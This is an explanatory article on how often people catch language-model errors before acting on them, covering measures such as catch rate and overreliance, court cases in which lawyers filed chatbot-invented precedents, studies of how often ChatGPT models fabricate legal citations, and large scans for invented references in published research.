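# How reliably people caught language model errors before acting on them

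## What it means to catch an error, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. A model may misstate a drug dose, write code with a security hole, or produce a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a source that does not exist or a quotation that its source does not contain. People often call such inventions hallucinations. When a chat assistant only writes text, a person has to file the lawsuit, take the pill or put the program online, so whoever reads the answer has a chance to catch a mistake before it has an effect. Here, *first reader* means the person who asked the AI and decides whether to use what it wrote.

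The quality of a model's answers is separate from the quality of what people do with them. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) makes this distinction for programming. Grading a model's output can show whether AI assistants generate insecure code, but not whether they make developers ship more insecure code, because developers edit, reject and rewrite the suggestions.

### From a wrong answer to its effect

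To catch an error, a reader first has to notice that something may be wrong. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on AI advice in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and describe two ways this can happen. The answer may contain a cue, such as a contradiction or an implausible figure, or the reader may know that a certain kind of content, such as citations, is often wrong. Readers can miss an error because they overlook a cue or because the answer gives none, since hallucinated answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats noticing as signal detection, a search for evidence of a problem, which lapses in attention, motivation or training can cause to fail. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503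 people in the United States, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, but a person who believes this can still miss a particular mistake.

The next step is checking, which Blanchard and colleagues divide into attempting and succeeding. The gap between the two can be wide. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each of them three right and three wrong answers. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. The number of such pages a person opened did not predict whether their final answer was right. This may be partly because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily turn up the same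 mistake. Some real errors also appear in search results, but a citation that a model invented is much easier to expose by searching.

Checking an answer and acting on the result are separate steps. A reader may suspect an answer is wrong and use it anyway, or reject it on a hunch without finding the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates detecting a problem from intervening in it, since intervention takes opportunity, ability and resources. For example, a clerk who doubts a reference ten minutes before a filing deadline may lack all three.

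After the first reader has used the answer, a *later check* may still catch the error. A later check is anyone or anything that examines the work afterwards, such as a judge, a peer reviewer or a security scan. Later checks fail when they look at something else or come after the damage, and sometimes there is no later check, as when a person follows bad medical advice at home. An error that nobody catches may still be harmless, for example if it is a false date in a paragraph that nobody relies on.

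### Accepting and rejecting

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI answers that a reader rejects or corrects before acting on them. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling or an attitude, so a person can distrust chatbots and still overrely on one.

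The table sorts 1,000 answers from an imaginary AI that is right nine times in ten. All the counts are illustrative.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer is right (900) | 855, appropriate reliance | 45, underreliance |
| AI answer is wrong (100) | 50, overreliance | 50, caught |

This reader's catch rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%, and the rate of underreliance is 45 out of 900, or 5%. A reader who rejects every answer would have a perfect catch rate, but would also reject all 900 right answers, an underreliance rate of 100%, and so would gain nothing from the AI.

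To put a number on the loss, suppose that readers who reject an answer work out their own and get it right 60% of the time. A reader who rejects everything then ends with 600 right answers, while one who accepts everything ends with 900, with a catch rate of zero. The reader in the table ends with 855 plus 60% of the 95 rejected, which makes 912. A more suspicious reader, who catches 80 of the wrong answers but also rejects 300 right ones, ends with 828, which is worse than accepting everything despite the higher catch rate.

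*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice using two separate traits. One is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the other is response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Greater ability always helps, while the best bias is neutral when the person and the AI are about equally accurate and leans toward acceptance when the AI is more accurate. A high catch rate can come from strong ability or from a tendency to reject advice, and telling these apart requires the figure for underreliance, which measures how often people reject correct advice.

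In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants' doubt behaved much like bias. Participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot, which served as a measure of doubt. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about two and a half times the odds of a correct final answer when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth of the odds when it was right. Participants gave the ratings after each answer, though, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found that the chatbot conflicted with another source.

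A four-cell table also requires a single answer and a single decision, and a chat often has neither. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people prompt, refine and prompt again, and may keep an answer's general direction while discarding particular facts. For such cases they propose measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final draft, or tracking how a person's reliance changes from turn to turn. The catch rate is clearest when an answer contains a definite claim that is either true or false.

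### Why lists of incidents give no catch rate

Much of what the public knows about AI errors comes from lists of cases in which something went wrong. These lists include only errors that the first reader missed and someone found later, so they leave out errors that first readers caught and errors that nobody found. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, covers only documents in which a court or tribunal addressed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and he describes the full set of fake citations as "necessarily wider".

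The arithmetic is short:

recorded cases = errors × (1 − first reader's catch rate) × later catch rate

The later catch rate has to count only errors that were both caught and listed, because an opponent who spots a fake citation may settle the matter quietly. Very different situations can produce a list of 100 cases, as these illustrative figures show.

| Errors made | First reader's catch rate | Later catch rate | Recorded cases | Errors that nobody caught |
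|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 12.5% | 100 | 700 |

The list is the same whether first readers catch nearly every error or only one in five. It gives one number, but the formula has three unknowns, so working out any one of them requires learning the other two by other means. The last column matters at least as much, because errors that nobody caught can do harm, and their number ranges from 100 to 700 for the same list.

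Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each of 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, involved overreliance on an AI system of any kind. The yearly number rose as AI spread, but it would also have risen if people had stayed equally careful and used AI more, or if reporters and judges had started looking harder for such cases.

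Still, unlike other evidence, incident records prove that a particular error got past a particular person under real pressure, with money or reputation at stake. They often show who found the error and what harm it did. They also give a minimum for the number of errors that got through, but not the total number of errors, caught and missed, so they can't be used to calculate the share that people caught.

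### Planted errors and chat records

In an experiment with *planted errors*, researchers put mistakes into an AI's output on purpose and count how many the participants reject. This is the surest way to know how many errors there were. Random assignment then lets the researchers compare people who saw a right answer with people who saw a wrong one, or people who used different interfaces.

Controlling the errors makes an experiment less realistic. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. The frequency of errors is artificial too. A chatbot that is wrong half the time, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, gives its users far more reason for suspicion than one that errs once in fifty answers, so a catch rate measured with one may not hold for the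 other. Yazan and colleagues had meant to draw all their questions from a public set on which chatbots had failed, but they found that current models answered most of these correctly and wrote five of the six themselves. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned that they had to install its tracking extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

Logs of real conversations avoid these problems because nobody staged the question and the person wanted the answer. But a log shows only what the user typed. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week. Only 11 of the 24 good habits of AI use on its list were visible in a chat window. In conversations where Claude produced a document, a program or other finished work, users checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points. Anthropic says polished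 work may make people less careful, or they may have checked it outside the chat, for example by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Logs also don't record the checks that readers make silently against what they already know.

Chat records also don't show whether the chatbot's answers were correct. To study when users object to a chatbot, Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and had a language model judge whether the chatbot's position was correct. On a sample of the chats, the verdicts of two such models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model that labeled users' replies as objections found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. Some users never replied at all, and they may have spotted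 the error and left, or believed the answer. Huang could not randomize whether the chatbot agreed with a user, so differences between conversations may reflect the topic or the kind of person. Logs like these can show how often people object openly, but people catch errors more often than that, by an unknown amount.

### The unassisted baseline

A low catch rate, even if measured reliably, doesn't by itself show that the AI is to blame for people's wrong answers, because some people who accept a wrong answer would have reached the same one alone. Assigning blame requires comparison with the *unassisted baseline*, which is how well comparable people do the same task without the AI.

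Suppose an AI gives 100 people the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and 30 of them end up with the right one. The catch rate is 30%. Now suppose they had all written down an answer before seeing the AI's, and 40 had been right. Of those 40, 28 kept their answer and 12 switched to the AI's. Of the 60 who started out wrong, two switched to the right answer. In the end 70 people had the wrong answer, but the AI had misled only 12 of them. Raees and Papangelis describe a measure called relative self-reliance, which counts only people who began with the right answer and then received wrong advice. Here it is 28 out of 40, or 70%. The catch rate shows how well readers protect against a wrong answer, while relative self-reliance shows how much a wrong answer harms readers who were right without it.

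In their review, 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer this way. Someone who has already committed to an answer has done some thinking that an ordinary chatbot user may skip, so the procedure could make people look more careful than they are.

A separate control group that never sees the AI avoids this problem. Sandoval and his colleagues used one when they asked 58 student programmers to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which memory errors easily become security holes, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group's. Without the control group, every bug in the assisted programs might have looked like the assistant's fault. Sandoval adds that doing no worse than the control group does not make the assisted code safe, since both groups wrote many bugs, and that high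 error rates in both groups can hide a real difference between them.

The choice of baseline also matters. Blanchard and colleagues list studies that compared AI users with people using a conventional search engine, with people using whatever resources they normally would, and with AI users who had seen no warning. The last comparison measures the effect of the warning, so it can't show whether the AI did any damage. Yazan and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results show how people handled the chatbot's wrong answers, but not whether the same people would have done better with a search engine alone.

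## Lawyers who filed invented court cases

Courts have left an unusually full public record of AI errors that lawyers missed before filing. Lawyers in the United States support their arguments with earlier decisions, which they cite by name, volume and page, so a reader can check whether a cited case exists. The opposing side has a motive to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds an invented case may describe it in a public decision.

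### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely reported case was a personal injury suit against the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for supporting precedents. They later explained that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions.

ChatGPT supplied invented court decisions, including Varghese v. China Southern Airlines and Shaboon v. Egyptair, along with quotations from them and references to further cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* puts the number of invented decisions at six or more. Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, counts seven in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). The text of Varghese named one of her colleagues, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel that decided it. This was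 plausible because Higginbotham does sometimes sit with the court that had supposedly heard the case. Anyone who looked up the volume and page given for Varghese would have found a different case.

Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more invented citations.

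On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and faulted them for standing by the invented cases as well as for filing them.

Castel attached a copy of Varghese to his decision, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, at first added the full text and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image of it. By June 2026 the only other court to have cited Varghese was Elrod's, which used it as an example of an invented case.

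### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he could find little data on them. He adds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that he had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

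Each entry is a court decision. The court must have found or implied that someone relied on false AI material, though Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. An entry may cover one fake citation or dozens, and many record only a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 587 American entries that involved lawyers. Of these, 158 had a fine or fee award of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000.

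The count grew quickly and then seemed to fall. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) lists 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July 27. Worldwide, Charlotin had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and, by November 23, 117 for the fourth.

The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database held 2,184 cases on October 10 and gained 150 by November 23, but on that later date it listed only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries must therefore have been older decisions. American entries rose from 1,240 on July 27 to 1,492 on October 12, or roughly 23 a week, about the same pace as from January to July. Some of these additions were probably late finds too.

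Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware ruled in November 2026 on a brief from the previous year. A fall in decisions during the summer of 2026 may reflect filings from the previous winter.

Some entries may not involve AI, because judges often infer AI use from the look of the error and the lawyer does not always admit it. Vaquill's count listed the AI tool as "Implied" for 321 of the 587 lawyer entries and "Unidentified" for another 145. Only 117 named a tool.

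People also made up citations before chatbots existed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point to one that a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with in 2009. Their checking software also found several citation errors in briefs written before language models. These examples do not show how common bad citations were then.

A New Jersey case shows how hard it can be to tell human errors from AI errors. In Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group, both the judge and the defense noticed that a brief attributed quotations to the wrong cases. Judge Evelyn Padin spent months considering whether AI had written it, held a hearing, and concluded that nobody had used generative AI. Above the Law's *It's Not An AI Hallucination* recounts that a colleague had told a paralegal the brief needed citations from the Third Circuit, the appeals court for that region. The paralegal kept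 the quotations, which came from other courts, and put the names of Third Circuit cases on them. The lawyer who signed the brief had reviewed only the first draft.

### Who files them

Vaquill counted 885 entries involving people representing themselves among the 1,492 American entries, or about 60%. The law firm MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* cites a figure of 27% for federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019. The comparison is loose, because Charlotin's database also covers state courts, and more than two thirds of the self-represented federal cases were prisoners' civil rights petitions.

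Liu and colleagues write that these litigants have trouble catching fake cases because they lack subscriptions to commercial legal databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They also have nobody else on their side to read the document before the opponent does.

The lawyers in the database mostly work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices in these cases, half were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than a thousand. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and in 18 of those it was some version of ChatGPT.

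These percentages cover only the lawyers in the database. Showing that small firms are more careless would require knowing what share of all AI-assisted briefs they file. Small firms do have fewer people to check a draft before filing. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, little support and personal troubles, all of which led lawyers into mistakes long before AI.

When lawyers in these cases explained themselves, their explanations usually amounted to not having checked. In Fletcher v. Experian, Elrod's court asked a lawyer named Heather Hersh how she had verified a brief with 16 invented quotations. She blamed free online versions of the cases, then admitted to some use of AI when the court asked directly. The court could not find the errors in any of the free case summaries she named, concluded that she had taken no steps to verify the brief, and fined her $2,500. Such lawyers seem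 to have skipped checking altogether, so their ability to notice a cue or judge an answer would not have mattered.

### How often the models invented cases

How many invented citations lawyers have to catch depends on the model. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave eight ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for legal documents like those that courts had flagged for invented citations. Each model had been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another.

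The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. A version of GPT-4o released in mid-2024 had the lowest rate, 1.23%. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, invented 6.57%, significantly more than the GPT-4o release of August 2024 (p = 0.001). These rates are for drafts that no person has read, and they leave out real cases that a model misquoted or misdescribed, so the full error rate is higher. The models might have done better on ordinary requests, though, since the researchers based theirs on filings that had already gone wrong.

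Research tools made for lawyers also hallucinate. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that tools built on legal databases did so in 17% to 33% of their answers. The Princeton test measured a share of citations, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there is more to check even when a smaller share is false. If each of the 92 requests produced one document per model, the test yielded 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations. The table shows how likely a document is to contain at least one invented case at each error rate, with 11 citations and with 22. It assumes that errors are independent, and the percentages will be lower if errors cluster in a few documents.

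| Share of citations invented | Chance of a fake among 11 | Chance of a fake among 22 | Citations to look up per fake found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (GPT-3.5) | 96% | over 99% | 4 |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 53% | 78% | 15 |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 13% | 24% | 81 |

A lawyer with a GPT-3.5 draft would have found an invented citation within the first few lookups and learned to distrust the rest. With the best GPT-4o version, the lawyer would look up about 80 real citations for every invented one. Each lookup takes as much effort as before, and the long run of real citations gives the lawyer a reason to stop checking.

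The citations have also become harder to check. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For GPT-4o, the median fell as low as 105. Less famous cases may make for a better argument, but lawyers usually have to look them up, while they can recognize a landmark from memory. Liu and colleagues add that a nonexistent case can take the longest to check. A failed search might mean that the case is fake, the citation has a typo, or the database is incomplete.

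### Campos and Munoz: one error and its readers

In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz, a March 2026 opinion from a California appeals court, describes how two fake cases got past two lawyers and a judicial officer. The State Bar of California's course packet *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion.

Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, had kept. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free. Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer to refuse shared custody, and cited Marriage of Twigg and Marriage of Teegarden as precedents on the emotional well-being of the parties. Twigg does not exist, and the page cited for it belongs to a criminal case. Teegarden is a real decision, but it has a different citation and concerns a husband with lupus who needed financial support. Munoz also cited Twigg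 in her declaration to the family court.

Torres's lawyer filed a reply that disputed Munoz's account but did not question Twigg. In September 2024 a commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard the case and decided against Torres. She told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling for her to sign, a common practice in some trial courts. The lawyer's draft cited Twigg and Teegarden, both invented cases, and the commissioner signed it. No transcript of the hearing exists, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed the cases there.

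Torres appealed, and his lawyer missed a deadline. When he asked the appeals court to reinstate the case, Bonar cited both precedents again to oppose him, and the court denied his request. Torres's side first pointed out that the cases did not exist when it made a second request, after August 2025. Bonar replied that both were valid and accused her opponent of failing to do basic legal research. She supplied two more volume references and an exact decision date for Twigg, all false. When the court ordered her to produce a copy of the opinion, she admitted that there was none.

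Bonar said that she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's official record. But Torres's lawyer had taken them from Bonar's side and put them in a document that the commissioner signed. Bonar then took the signature as evidence that her own mistaken citations were real. If three readers each independently caught half of all fake cases, only one fake in eight would get past all three, but if each reader assumes that another has checked, three may catch no more fakes than a single reader would.

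The judges traced only part of the error to its origin. Munoz had found Twigg in a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger calling herself Sassafras Patterdale, which a paralegal friend had sent her and the family had read at dinner. It did not emerge whether the blogger had used AI. The extra references and the date were not in the article. Bonar told the court that she could not remember where she had found them, that she had been using online resources including AI, and that the false information might have come from there. The judges thought AI had apparently generated the Teegarden citation. It is therefore unclear who first read the invented material.

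The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. It also held that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses her discretion, but it let the ruling stand. The judges reasoned that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and raised no objection.

### Opponents and judges as later checks

Another case in the State Bar packet, Noland v. Land of the Free, came before a different California appeals court in September 2025. The employee's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted his briefs and had ChatGPT "enhance" them. He then ran the results through other AI programs to look for errors and filed them without reading them. Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, though most of the cases were real. One quotation, on the rules for a second summary judgment motion, was attributed to a decision that does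 not mention summary judgment. Mostafavi told the court he had not known that AI could invent legal sources.

The opposing lawyers answered Mostafavi's arguments without noticing the fakes, and seem to have learned of them only when the court asked him to explain. The court fined him $10,000. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, it also refused to award the other side its legal fees because its lawyers had not reported the fakes. Two months later, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, and said that judges should not be the last line of defense. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations only when something about them looked wrong.

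Judges found the fakes in several other cases. In an appeal described in the UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges were preparing for oral argument when they noticed at least three cases that seemed fictitious and ten more that misstated the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised the problem. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a federal case in Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*. On each side, neither the out-of-state lawyer nor the local lawyer who signed the filing caught them. The judge did, and removed every lawyer from the case.

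Opposing lawyers have also caught false citations, at some expense. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer in October 2026 to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that awarded a lawyer fees for dealing with an opponent's bad citations. The court let the opponent refile without the fake cases, but not add other cases in their place. Barago also warns that a lawyer who learns of fakes from an opponent may not tell the court, so the opponent may need to.

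In the dispute behind the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a judge relied on an invented case even though a lawyer had pointed out that it was fake. A mother had sought a restraining order to protect her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited the invented case, Enrique M. v. Angelina V., and misstated the legal definition of abuse. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge about both errors. The judge still denied the order, in language copied from the father's brief, including the fake case, the wrong definition and a missing space after a section symbol. The appeals court reversed the ruling in May 2026, more than 17 months later, and sent the matter to a new judge. The appeals judges did not say how the fake case had come about and never mentioned AI, so the case is better evidence about how well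 later checks work than about language models.

Judges have introduced false material too. Langham's figures include four American entries attributed to judges in 2025 and four more in the first seven months of 2026. In Campos and Munoz, the appeals judges cited a 2025 Georgia decision that reversed a trial court's order because the order contained fake cases. They also said judges who do not use AI should still verify the citations in any draft order a lawyer submits.

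As Vaquill describes it, the database has columns for the court, the party, the tool and the penalty, but none for who noticed the invented cases, so it doesn't show how many were caught by opponents and how many by judges. Judges also have limited time to look for such errors. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited just one real case, which the opponent had supplied. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, she wrote that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors.

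### Whether the cases are few or mostly unseen

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts about 955 documented cases among the roughly 40 million lawsuits that Americans have brought since January 2023. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* puts the rate at one in 41,000, or about 0.002%, and estimates that those lawsuits contained some 200 million filings.

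LexBlog notes that the denominator includes filings prepared without AI, and that many filings are forms and notices with no citations. Like any list of incidents, the numerator includes only errors that someone caught and reported, a limitation that UNC Law Library finds chilling.

By a rough calculation, the 955 documented cases could be a small fraction of the drafts that contained invented cases. Suppose people used chatbots to draft one in 200 of the 200 million filings, or a million briefs, with 11 citations each. At the lowest error rate in the Princeton test, about 130,000 of those drafts would have contained an invented case, and the documented cases are less than 1% of that. If people used chatbots for only one filing in 2,000, about 13,000 drafts would still have contained an invented case. The share of filings is a guess, but the expected number of drafts with fakes would be as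 low as 955 only if AI drafting were much rarer than one filing in 2,000.

The count doesn't separate the missing fakes that first readers removed from those that went into the record. First readers may well have removed most of them, because a lawyer who looks up every citation will almost always find out if a case does not exist. But in Noland and in Campos and Munoz, opposing lawyers who had strong reasons to check missed fakes that a single search would have exposed, so other fakes have probably gone into the record unnoticed.

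Charlotin credits the recent fall mainly to better models and tools. The Princeton results partly support him, since a modern ChatGPT invents far fewer citations than the model behind the early scandals. But the timing does not fit well. American entries rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, after the error rate had already dropped from around 25% to a few percent. More people using AI for legal work, or more judges looking for fakes, must have outweighed the improvement. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, also did worse than its mid-2024 predecessors. Models released in 2026 may do better, but Liu and colleagues did not test them.

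The count could also fall for other reasons. After three years of publicity, more lawyers may be checking their citations, some of them with automated checkers. Judges who have seen many such filings may strike a citation without writing about it. Liu and colleagues say that hallucinated filings are growing steadily, but their chart shows a running total, which can only rise, and they finished before most of the quarterly figures for 2026 existed. If the fall is real, it is recent and modest. The count dropped 19% from the first quarter to the third, and more third-quarter entries may still be added.

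### Subtler errors

Errors that are harder to spot may also be replacing fake cases. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law attributed to real cases. Her court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief before her, and one of the decisions it cited had held the opposite of what the lawyer claimed. Calvert makes a similar point in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) about false claims and quotations that are hard to discover.

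These are judges' and commentators' impressions, and Elrod gave no count by type. Subtle errors were also there from the beginning. Charlotin's entry for Mata lists seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation alongside the fabricated cases. As models invent fewer cases, misquotations may make up a larger share of the remaining errors without having become more common. The Princeton error rates can't settle this, because they exclude misquotations and misstatements.

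Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in real filings into five kinds, and each takes a different amount of work to catch. An invented case does not appear in a search. A citation that joins the name of one case to the volume and page of another leads to the wrong decision, which the reader will notice on opening it. To catch a wrong page number, the reader has to turn to the page. To catch a false quotation, the reader has to search the decision for the quoted words, which may differ from the original by a single synonym. To check whether a decision supports what a brief says about it, the reader has to read and understand the decision. An opponent who only confirms that every case exists will catch the first kind of error and perhaps the second, but miss the others.

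Some lawyers have corrected only the visible part of an error. In the Oregon case Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a party deleted the fake cases from its filing but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly established. The court called this a coverup, and the case produced the largest penalty against a lawyer that Vaquill found in the American entries, $110,204.38. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a matter before the Delaware Court of Chancery in November 2026, in which a lawyer had removed the quotation marks from some invented quotations but left the false propositions in place. Without the quotation marks, there was no exact wording to search for, so a reader could find the error only by knowing the law or reading the cases.

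## Invented references in published papers and reports

Courts record an invented citation only when somebody notices it, but anyone can look up every reference in published research, including the ones nobody doubted. Researchers can therefore count the invented references that nobody caught before publication and divide by the number of references in print. Authors have the first chance to catch an invented reference. The next check is peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a manuscript before accepting it.

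References are also easier to judge than most language model output, because the cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied them for that reason in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They argue that science, with its indexes and layers of editing, is probably the field best placed to catch such errors.

### The large scans

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026). The software searched for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and employees checked those it flagged. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had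 evaluated each paper. GPTZero benefits commercially from concern about false citations, but it published every listed reference with its reason for rejecting it, so readers can check the work.

An independent scan suggests that GPTZero's list is too short. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) counted only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, not wrong years or venues. They found at least two likely invented references in about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025, while GPTZero confirmed at least one in only about one in 90. Part of the gap may arise because the scan counted likely inventions and GPTZero counted confirmed ones. But GPTZero also says it found hundreds of invented references and published 100 that it had confirmed and not previously reported.

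The largest scan of biomedical articles for fabricated references appeared in The Lancet in May 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, all from the open part of PubMed Central, an American archive. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the software fetched the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with what the paper claimed to cite. When the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited work and called the reference fabricated if none of them had it. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025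 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues worked on a similar scale but estimated the total number of invented references instead of labelling individual ones. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints, which are manuscripts posted without waiting for peer review, and measured the share whose titles they could not find in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. That share was fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated it as the ordinary rate of typing and matching errors and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in the biology collection bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. They estimate that the four collections contained 146,932 invented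 references in 2025.

The two biomedical estimates are far apart. Papers in the PubMed Central sample used by Zhao and colleagues had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025. They excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, which probably include many fakes, since an invented paper has no identifier of its own. Zhao and colleagues could have overcounted, because anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would add to the excess. The true rate probably lies between the two.

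### False alarms

Invented references are so rare that a checker can be right about nearly every reference it scans and still be wrong about most of those it flags. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used software to check 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at AI and computer security conferences. The software flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen people spent about a month looking them up. They confirmed 739 as invalid. The other 1,791 made up 71% of the flags, but fewer than one in a thousand of the references scanned.

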